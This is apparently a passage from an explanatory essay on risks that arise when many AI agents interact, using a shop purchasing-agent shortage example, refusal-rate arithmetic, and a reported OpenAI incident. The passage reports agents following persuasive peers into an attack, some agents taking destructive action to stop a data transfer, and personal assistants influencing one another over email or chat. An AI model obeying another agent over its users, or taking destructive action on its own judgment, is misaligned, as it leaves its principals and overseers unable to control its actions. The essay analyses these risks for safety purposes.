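Aligning each agent with its own user may not be enough when there are many agents. Suppose 1,000 shops use purchasing agents, each of which normally orders 100 boxes of a product a week, and the supplier can make 110,000 a week. A rumour of a shortage leads every agent to order 20% more, as a careful human buyer might. Total orders rise to 120,000, which creates a real shortage of 10,000 boxes and gives the agents a reason to order even more. No agent broke a rule or was trying to leave anyone short. Better alignment with each shop's wishes wouldn't help, because each shop wants its shelves full.

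Refusals also provide less protection in a group of agents. If a lone agent refuses a harmful request, the work stops, but in a group the request can pass to another agent. If each of 1,200 agents would refuse 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 12 would still agree. Even with a refusal rate of 99.9%, there is a 70% chance that at least one would agree.

At OpenAI, some agents left the message board, and some even took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The attack continued without them. A safety test of only those agents would have given an encouraging result.

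The agents do not need a shared owner either. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that people's personal assistants could influence one another through email, Slack or WhatsApp, much as OpenAI's agents did through the software store, even if each assistant had its own sandbox.

OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from persuasive peers. This should reduce the number of agents that go along with a bad plan, but it wouldn't prevent the product shortage, where nobody sends a bad instruction. The supplier could prevent the shortage by limiting each shop's share of the stock and enforcing the limit on every order. It would then have to decide what to do about a shop that really needs more.
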